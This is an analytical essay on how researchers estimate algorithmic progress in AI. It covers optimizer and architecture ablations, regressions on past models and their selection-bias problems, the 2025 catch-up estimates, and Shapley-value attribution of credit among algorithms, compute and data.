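Sanderson and colleagues ran these tests to support a distinction between two types of innovation. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help greatly at large scale but help little or even do harm at small scale. From published results, they classify three innovations as compute-dependent: the Transformer (with an estimated gain of 20–50), sparse attention (4.8–7) and mixture-of-experts models (7–11), which use only some of their parameters for each token. They classify layer normalization (1.67) and rotary encoding (1.7) as compute-independent.

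Some of these estimates are rough. The figure of 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from dividing the 30.8 million GPU hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.8 million used for DeepSeek-V3. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in other ways, including the type of GPU used.

The experiments support the distinction only weakly. The joint gain from the supposedly compute-independent parts fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger one, which was only twice the size. The compute-dependent parts did better in the larger model, but only well enough to have roughly no effect. Their figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with the definition of the gain. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both below the baseline's lowest loss of 3.542, so each should have had a gain of at least 1.

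Josephson, who co-wrote the study, credits compute-dependent innovations with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That share depends partly on the choice of scale. Multiplying the lower ends of the study's estimates gives a 672-fold gain for the compute-dependent innovations and a 2.8-fold gain for the others. The compute-dependent innovations account for over 99% of the total if the two gains are added, but 86% on a log scale. This calculation assumes that all of the published gains multiply.

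### Replacing the optimizer

Optimizers are especially hard to ablate because no model can train without one. A researcher can only replace one optimizer with another, which needs its own settings. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD's best learning rate was 0.5 in a setting where Adam's was 0.001. If they had kept Adam's learning rate for SGD, they would mainly have measured the effect of a learning rate 500 times too small.

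The gain from Adam also depends on the batch size, the number of text passages that the optimizer averages over before each update. Srećković and colleagues trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, and for each optimizer they tuned both the learning rate and the momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. They reported perplexity, where lower is better:

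| Batch size | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

All six models trained on the same amount of text, so they used essentially the same compute. Converted to loss, Adam's advantage over SGD is 0.07 at the smallest batch size and 0.81 at the largest. The advantage can disappear with even smaller batches. SGD overtook Adam in a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 850,000 steps on batches of 16 passages.

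Srećković and colleagues explain the pattern with sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that the true gradient for one parameter is g, and that the gradients from single passages scatter around it with a standard deviation of σ. With a batch of B passages, the average sign is

erf(√(B/2) · g/σ)

where erf is a standard function that is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. If g/σ is 0.01, a batch of 64 has the correct sign 53% of the time and a batch of 1,024 has it 63% of the time. The average movement in the right direction per step then rises from 0.06 to 0.25, or about fourfold. SGD moves by g on average whatever the batch size. At a fixed amount of text, a batch 16 times as large leaves a sixteenth as many steps. Sign descent partly makes up for this with better steps, and SGD does not.

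Developers use large batches because they can divide them among many chips. Adam's advantage in practice therefore comes partly from parallel hardware, which SGD can't exploit nearly as well. Adam contributes little or nothing per operation if SGD can use tiny batches, but it contributes a huge amount if both optimizers must use the large batches of a real training run.

How much Adam helps also depends on the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or the RMSProp optimizer instead of Adam. Their gain of 1.67 for AdamW applies to a small Transformer with a batch size of 64 and the SGD settings that Srećković and colleagues recommend.

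An optimizer's update has a direction and a length. At a batch size of 1,024, Srećković and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of Adam's or SGD's direction and Adam's or SGD's length. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, and SGD's direction with Adam's length performed about as badly as SGD. Direction therefore accounts for almost all of Adam's gain over SGD, whichever of the two is switched first.

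### How well did researchers tune the rival?

The inventor of a new method has more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the old method it has to beat. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers with claimed speed-ups over AdamW of between 1.4 and 3 times. These claims are individually too high, and they can't be multiplied together into a gain of more than 1,000 times, because most of the methods are alternatives to one another.

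Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time and repeated the process until no change improved the loss appreciably. They then calculated each optimizer's speed-up, which is how many times as much text AdamW would need to match it. No speed-up was above 1.4. The best optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. The speed-up from these matrix-based optimizers was about 1.3 to 1.4 in the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

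Many of the claimed twofold speed-ups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Researchers often took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Researchers could therefore report a twofold speed-up for a new optimizer that was no better than well-tuned AdamW. Changing the learning rate can also matter more than any single component in Gundlach and colleagues' table, where the largest gain is 1.87-fold.

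Careful tuning does not always make a comparison fair. When Sophia's developers compared their optimizer with AdamW, they tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

The ranking of the optimizers also changes with the experiment. Muon was best when the models trained on up to four times the standard 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. In a concurrent benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that two refinements of Adam beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, because they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov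 and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of up to 100,000.

The small remaining gain at 1.2 billion parameters could be even smaller when measured in computation. Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by the number of training tokens, but the matrix-based methods need up to 10% more computation per step even when well implemented. In the worst case, this would cancel a 1.1-fold speed-up. A scaling law fitted to their results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. However, they didn't train a model that large, and the Chinese developer Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train its much larger model Kimi K2, so not all practitioners expect Muon to lose its advantage at larger scales.

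An earlier case involved architectures. By 2017, several new recurrent networks, which like the LSTM process text one token at a time, had beaten the LSTM on standard tests. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested two of them. One was the Recurrent Highway Network, and the other was a design found by automated search. They used an automatic tuner that needed thousands of trials and gave every design the same number of parameters. These are the perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

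| Design | Best earlier published result | Result after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Before the tuning, replacing the LSTM with the design from automated search seemed to lower perplexity by 5 points, but afterwards it raised perplexity by 1.4. Melis and colleagues consider any difference above 1 point statistically robust. They can't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

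They also removed individual features, whose value can depend heavily on the data. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which helps prevent it from memorizing the text. Removing one form of dropout from the best LSTM worsened its perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM on a large body of web text, the dropout settings from 2017 worsened its loss from 5.9 to 6.5. A network is liable to memorize a small text that it trains on many times, but it has little opportunity to do so when the text is always fresh. Copying the best LSTM recipe of 2017 exactly would have made the Transformer's advantage look larger than it was.

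### Are the experiments too small and too lightly tuned?

The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues use about eight million times less compute than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023. They reply that researchers originally tested many of these innovations at only slightly larger scales. They also trained the modern and Retro Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both. From this, they infer that none of the four reverted components becomes much more valuable with scale. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because one component could gain value as another loses it. Their own interaction test also gives reason to be cautious about inferring the effects of single parts from a joint result.

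They concede that better tuning might shrink the gaps they measured, or even change how those gaps vary with compute, and that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. But they note that their Transformers improve with compute at a rate that matches other researchers' measurements, and that searching all the settings at every size would be infeasible. The match is some evidence that the modern baseline was well tuned, though little evidence that the reverted versions were.

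If the old parts ran with unsuitable settings, the true gains from single components are even smaller than the table suggests. That would strengthen Gundlach and colleagues' claim that most individual innovations matter little at small scale. A poorly tuned baseline would make the measured gains too low, but they took its settings from recent work on Transformers, so this seems the smaller risk.

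A more serious worry is that small experiments miss the benefit of preventing failed runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more stable and reliable. A small model that fails is easy to restart, whereas a failed frontier run can waste months of work. If an ablation compares only successful runs, a component gets no credit for preventing failures.

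Josephson acknowledges that the nanoGPT models in his team's study were small too, and that the team held the training data fixed. The researcher Tom Davidson disputes the view that important algorithms need large-scale tests. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs take place at the frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which could be enough to reveal a benefit that appears only with scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a much older and slower chip.

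## Can regression on past models separate compute from algorithms?

Unlike an ablation, a regression requires no new training runs. An analyst lists models that developers have already trained, with each model's performance, compute, data and publication date, and fits a formula that predicts performance from the other columns. The simplest such formula for loss is

ln L = c − a·ln C − b·Y

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, Y is the year, and a, b and c are fitted constants. a measures how steeply loss falls with compute among models of the same date. b measures how much loss falls per year among models with the same compute, and analysts read it as algorithmic progress. On that reading, algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(b/a) each year. If a and b are both 0.05, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year from algorithms alone, doubling every 8.3 months.

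The constant b is the trend that remains after subtracting the effect of compute, not a direct measure of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual in economics. Economists subtract from an economy's growth the part that more capital and labor would explain, and call the remainder total factor productivity. It includes new technology, but also better schooling, better management and errors in the data. Under standard assumptions about competition, economists can infer how much weight to give capital and labor from the share of income that goes to each. AI analysts have no such market data for the weight of compute in a model's loss, so they have to estimate that weight (a) from the same data as b, and an error in one produces an error in the other.

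In AI, too, the remainder can include things few people would call algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In an experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59, as much as nearly four years of that progress. Splitting words into smaller tokens lowered an older LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, or more than three years' worth. Models also now use longer passages of text, and a rough calculation puts the yearly benefit at 10–60% of that from algorithms. Ho and colleagues reply that most of these changes add noise or happened only once, and that yearly changes in test procedure are too small to explain a 10% annual fall. That is a good answer for test procedure, but better training text still counts toward the year coefficient.

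### The two founding models

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to ImageNet, a standard test in which a network has to name the object in a photograph. Leaving out the noise term, their formula for accuracy P is

P = σ(C_eff) × σ(D_eff)

C_eff = α₁ + α_year·(Year − 2012) + α_compute·ln(compute)

D_eff = β₁ + β_year·(Year − 2012) + β_data·ln(data)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. C_eff and D_eff are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either limits accuracy. If the data term is 0.8, for example, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 80%. The year appears in both lines, so algorithms can improve over time in their use of compute, data, or both.

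The fitted values of α_year and α_compute are 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of progress was worth slightly more than multiplying compute by 2.7. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data. On average, effective compute doubled every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. That is a 2.5-fold gain per year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to about 10-fold. The coefficient for progress in using data was 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero.

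For language models, Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law for parameters N and training tokens D and let the efficiency of each grow at a constant rate:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−α_year·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_year·(Y − Y₀))

They left out the floor on loss because they could not estimate it well from their data, and allowed A and B to differ among the three test texts. Effective parameters grow at a rate of α_year/α and effective data at β_year/β. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two rates. The fitted values give 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year, for parameters and 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year, for data. At the combined rate of 0.96 a year, effective compute doubles every 8.7 months, and the compute needed for a given performance halves in the same time. Across resamples of the 231 models, the median doubling time was 8.4 months,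 with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

On those figures, nearly all the progress came from better use of data, but neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. Resamples that gave a high value for one gave a low value for the other, so their combined effect on compute varied less than either did. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI article by one of the study's authors, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters. The regression therefore tells us more about total progress than about how it divides between data and parameters.

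The 22,000-fold gain for 2014–2023 comes from extending a constant doubling time over nine years, so small differences in the doubling time change the result greatly. A doubling time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000-fold, but the preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives 7,400-fold. The ends of that estimate's interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. The data contain no 22,000-fold gain, because no early researcher had enough compute to match a 2023 model.

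Ho and colleagues are less certain about the rate in the version of the study published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a 64-fold to 1.5-fold gain per year. The interval is wider mainly because it pools the results of many versions of the formula. Their preferred formula alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Since nobody knows which formula is right, the pooled interval is the better guide to the uncertainty.

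### When compute and the calendar move together

Suppose that compute quadrupled every year and that all models of a given year used the same amount. The logarithm of compute would rise by 1.386 a year. If the logarithm of loss fell by 0.10 a year, the data would determine only the sum 1.386a + b = 0.10, and every pair of constants with that sum would fit equally well. Three such pairs are:

| a | Yearly fall in ln L due to compute | Remainder (b) | Implied yearly gain from algorithms |
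|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.003 | 1.04-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 7-fold |

The same history is thus consistent both with algorithms that barely improved and with algorithms that became seven times as efficient every year. The implied gain changes so much because a lower value of a attributes more of the fall in loss to algorithms and also makes each unit of that fall equivalent to more compute.

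The regression is possible only because real models do not follow the trend exactly. In any year, some laboratories train much smaller models than others. All the information that separates a from b comes from models that were unusually large or small for their date. Ho and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, because developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time.

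Several results suggest that the available data are barely sufficient. Erdil and Besiroglu found that quite different sets of coefficients could fit the image data about equally well. Depending on the version of the formula, 2–5% of their resamples ended up at one of these alternatives. They also had to add prior assumptions that pull the coefficients toward zero, because without them about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. And they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate of progress for each year, so they assumed a steady pace.

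Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The best version had an error of 0.0485, and the one they chose had an error of 0.0486 with two fewer parameters. Versions that let the exponents differ or change over time predicted almost as well, explaining 88–91% of the variation compared with 91% for the chosen one. The choice matters because a changing exponent implies a different kind of progress, in which new algorithms increase the benefit of each further doubling of compute. Since the versions predict about equally well, their accuracy is weak evidence for one kind of progress over the other.

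The definition of training data also affects the result. If D is the size of the dataset, the doubling time is 8.4 months. If D counts a token each time the model saw it in training, the doubling time is 3.5 months (an 11-fold yearly gain) when models with an unknown number of passes are excluded, and 9.1 months (2.5-fold) when they are assumed to have made a single pass. Ho and colleagues consider the estimates broadly consistent because their intervals overlap, but they overlap partly because they are so wide. Another check, adding the floor on loss back into the formula, barely changed the doubling time. But the fitted floor was about zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly.

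The result also depends on having Transformers in the data. When Ho and colleagues fitted only the non-Transformer models, about half of the data, the central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time would mean that newer models needed more compute than older ones for the same performance, so this subset is too small to show whether algorithms for these designs improved at all.

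They also used the regression to estimate the value of the Transformer, by adding a term for whether each model was a Transformer. The compute-equivalent gain was 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress since 2014 on a logarithmic scale. That central estimate is close to the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured experimentally at the higher of two losses. But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the regression's figure is for a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten billion times the compute the small Transformers needed to reach that loss. The Transformer term also has the same weakness as the year coefficient, since Transformers are newer and generally larger than the models they replaced.

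Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved a related limit in economics. Without further assumptions, a record of one economy's output, inputs and prices is not enough to determine both how easily firms can substitute capital for labor and whether technical change favors one over the other. If firms use more capital per worker than they did a year earlier, they may have chosen differently from the same set of techniques, or new techniques may have made capital more useful. For any assumed ease of substitution, some path of technical change reproduces the record. Economists usually get around this by assuming a simple path, such as a constant rate of improvement for each input. Both founding AI studies make the same type of assumption.

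Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how this could matter for AI. In the conventional model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the amount of training compute. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. As long as T is larger than A, the two models give identical capabilities every year, so a regression on data from that period can't distinguish them. They diverge only if compute stops growing and algorithms catch up with it. Capability then keeps rising in the first model but stalls at T² in the second.

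The theorem does not apply directly to the AI regressions, because they draw on many laboratories with different budgets in the same year instead of one combined history. Comparing models within a year can in principle reveal the effect of compute, but only if the laboratories with larger budgets did not have systematically better or worse algorithms.

### Laboratories choose their own budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this condition probably fails. In Ho and colleagues' formula, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory in a given year has equally good methods. Taken literally, this would mean that in 2025 a university group had algorithms as good as Anthropic's. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of or behind the average for their date. To keep the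 algebra simple, the argument considers only dataset size and leaves out the floor on loss and the limit from model size:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

An analyst cannot observe ε and so has to leave it out of the regression. This would do little harm if ε were unrelated to D. But laboratories can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. Suppose that those with better methods also choose larger datasets. Their models have low loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes all of it to the data and overestimates β. In a large sample, the estimate approaches

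β × (1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

The covariance, Cov(ln D, ε), measures how strongly dataset size and the quality of methods vary together. V is the variation in dataset size that remains after removing its trend over time, which the regression needs in order to work. When most models are close to the trend, V is small, and even slight selection causes a large error.

An error in β produces an opposite error in the year coefficient, β_year, because the regression has to match the same overall trend. If β is too high, β_year is too low, and both errors lower the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in using data, which is β_year/β. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

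Whitfill sees plausible arguments for either a positive or a negative correlation between dataset size and quality of methods. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and algorithms. But a company whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 lowered the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, which nobody has measured.

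Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the algorithm fixed suggest that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Selection cannot occur in these experiments, and they give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, Whitfill's first estimate is that the regression overstates it about ninefold. If the same correction applied to effective compute as a whole, the doubling time would lengthen from 8.4 months to more than six years.

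Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many reasons other than selection, and the equations in the note support this caution. The ninefold figure comes from correcting β but not β_year, and selection strong enough to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04 would also have raised β_year. Correcting both gives a true yearly rate of about 0.10 − 0.89g, where g is the yearly growth of the logarithm of dataset size. If datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, as they almost certainly did, this rate is negative, which would mean that algorithms got worse during a period that included the invention of the Transformer. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two values of β.

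Ho and colleagues had already offered a different explanation for their low exponents. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which a steep scaling law and a shallow one give similar predictions. They may be right, but a range too narrow to determine β is also too narrow to determine their estimate of progress, which is a ratio with β in the denominator.

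*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI post by a coauthor of the 2024 study, accepts that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of that study. It still defends a rate of several-fold a year, because estimates from different methods, statements by AI companies and individual case studies all point to rapid progress. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Comparing two models with equal compute leaves less room for error in *a*, although the gain still includes better data and any preparation for that type of test. The agreement among statistical methods is less reassuring, since Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all estimates from models that developers chose to build.

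Adding more terms to the regression partly helps. Mertens and colleagues include a term for each developer, which accounts for lasting differences between companies but not for a company using its best methods on its largest model. Whitfill proposes running experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or looking for events that changed a lab's compute without affecting its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be such an event, although a lab short of chips may also work harder on efficiency.

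### Faster estimates from 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose lead author is also Anson Ho, estimates the effect of compute separately. The first step combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of each model's capability. The paper then uses the formula

capability = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama series, each with four models of different sizes. Models of one generation share a training recipe, so neither the date nor the quality of the algorithms should vary with size. This greatly reduces both the overlap with time and the selection that Whitfill describes.

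The average value of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the method uses twelve models from one company to represent the whole industry, and the three generations give different estimates. The estimated yearly gain is 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, and the full uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume k stays constant over time, because they had too little data to test whether it changes.

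The highest of the new estimates comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) sets a series of thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, rather than fitting a formula for the effect of compute. For each threshold, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through their compute and release dates. The slope shows how quickly the compute needed to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median slope implies a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold.

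The median is more trustworthy than the weighted average. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly fall ranges from about 2-fold at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at a score of 45. The weights are subjective, and the four highest thresholds get no weight because so few models had reached them. Leaving out the threshold of 45 lowers the weighted average from 60-fold to about 25-fold. A critic suspected that two models with unusually high compute for their ability, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, explained the result. When MIRI repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that claim.

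| Estimate | Models and measure | Yearly gain | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Language models of 2012–2023, loss | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | Same | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models, combined test scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
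| MIRI | Language models of 2023–2025, index of ten tests | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 across thresholds |

Some of the increase down the table may be real acceleration, but the estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, whereas the two from 2025 use test scores that also reflect post-training. MIRI counts only pretraining compute, but it tests reasoning models at their highest setting, where they use much more compute per answer than older models. If a developer gets a higher score by using more compute on answers, the gain looks like algorithmic progress. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the kinds of tasks in the tests, or on some of the questions themselves.

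A comparison of two Alibaba models suggests that these effects are not the whole explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. It scored higher with reasoning switched on, though it used many more tokens. But the two models were also very close in ability before any post-training. They are a favorable example, since MIRI chose them partly because each was unusually efficient for its date.

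Unlike the earlier studies, MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast algorithms improve the best model that a given amount of compute can produce. If algorithms only multiplied compute, by the same factor at every scale, the two rates would be equal. In practice, followers can have advantages that leaders lack. They know that the capability is achievable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, while MIRI includes them because distillation is one way developers catch up.

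Errors in the data also bias MIRI's estimate. At each threshold, the method selects the models with the lowest estimated compute, so it tends to pick models whose compute estimates are too low. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year because of a few such errors. A regression on all models is less sensitive to this problem, since overestimates can offset underestimates.

MIRI's overall estimate of catch-up progress, after considering other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's post gives a personal best guess of 10-fold for progress including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The catch-up rate is the more useful rate for predicting how soon other developers could match a current frontier model. It is a poor basis for dividing credit for the frontier's own advance, because a follower's compute savings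 may depend on compute the leader has already used.

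## What does the Shapley value settle, and what does it leave to choice?

Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value to turn their regression predictions into shares of credit, as did Ho and colleagues. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced.

### One improvement in six orders

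Let v(S) be the improvement over the old system when only the factors in the set S have their new values. With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second is what factor i adds once those factors are in place. With three factors there are six orders. Each factor comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two (once after each of the others).

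Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image classifiers can supply a realistic case. It takes as its starting point AlexNet, a network from 2012, and predicts an accuracy of 60.7% for it. Suppose that a later network has eight more years of algorithmic progress, 1,000 times the compute and 100 times as many training images. The published coefficients then give these predictions:

| What is new | Predicted accuracy |
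|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% |
| Algorithms | 78.4% |
| Compute | 75.0% |
| Data | 62.9% |
| Algorithms and compute | 84.0% |
| Algorithms and data | 80.9% |
| Compute and data | 77.8% |
| All three | 86.8% |

In a real comparison, developers would have built only the first and last of these eight systems. The total gain is 26.1 percentage points, and each order of introduction divides it differently:

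| Order | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, compute, data | 17.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Algorithms, data, compute | 17.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Compute, algorithms, data | 9.1 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 9.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Data, algorithms, compute | 18.0 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 9.0 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13.4 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

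Algorithms therefore get 51% of the credit, compute 39% and data 10%. The 51% is an average over all the orders in which the factors can be added, and the share for algorithms in a single order ranges from 34% to 69%.

### Is equal splitting a finding?

The case for this average over other rules rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole improvement.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal credit.
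- Linearity: if the outcome is a weighted sum of two measures, such as two test scores, each factor's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for the two.
- Null player: a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. It splits each interaction equally among the factors involved, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) gives a short proof. An interaction among k factors appears only when the last of them is added. In a random order, each of the k is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/k of the interaction on average.

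In the example above, algorithms alone add 17.7 points and compute alone adds 14.3, but together they add only 23.4. The Shapley value subtracts half of the 8.6-point overlap from each. Subtracting all of it from algorithms would give them 35% of the total, while subtracting all of it from compute would give algorithms 68%. As with the corner of the field, nothing in the formula favors one of these divisions over the others.

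So equal splitting is a well-motivated convention. An interaction between two factors disappears if either goes back to its old value, so they are interchangeable within it, and symmetry gives them equal parts. Linearity then lets us divide each interaction separately and add up the results. Someone could reasonably reject either axiom. A company that had spent nine times as much on chips as on research might want to divide the joint gain nine to one, which violates symmetry because costs do not appear in v. Splitting an interaction in proportion to the factors' separate gains is also coherent, but it violates linearity. There are infinitely many ways to divide one number among several factors, as Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, and the axioms reduce these to one only for people who accept them all.

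### The shares for vision and language

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to eleven pairs of image networks. The pairs with the highest and lowest shares for algorithms both involve ResNeXt-101, which dates from the mid-2010s. BiT-L dates from the end of the decade.

| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
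| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Ho and colleagues divided the fall in perplexity from one language model to another in the same way. Their four factors are the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently models use each. The algorithmic share below is the sum of the two efficiency shares.

| Pair | More parameters | More data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
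| Transformer (2018) → GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| Transformer (2018) → Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 12.8% |

The study's headline ranges, 5–40% for algorithms and 60–95% for scaling, come from the spread across pairs like these and are not margins of error. The table gives a single figure for each pair and does not account for uncertainty in the fitted formula.

Both formulas use the date as their only measure of algorithmic quality, so the 41% credited to the step to the LSTM reflects four years of average progress, not the LSTM's own contribution.

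In both fields, the algorithmic share is lower for later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the main reason is that spending on compute began to outpace algorithmic improvement, especially around the time of GPT-2. They also consider whether the Transformer was a pivotal invention and later ones mattered less, or whether innovation was slowing generally. They find both explanations less convincing because a separate test showed no clear slowdown after 2018, though they acknowledge that the test had little statistical power.

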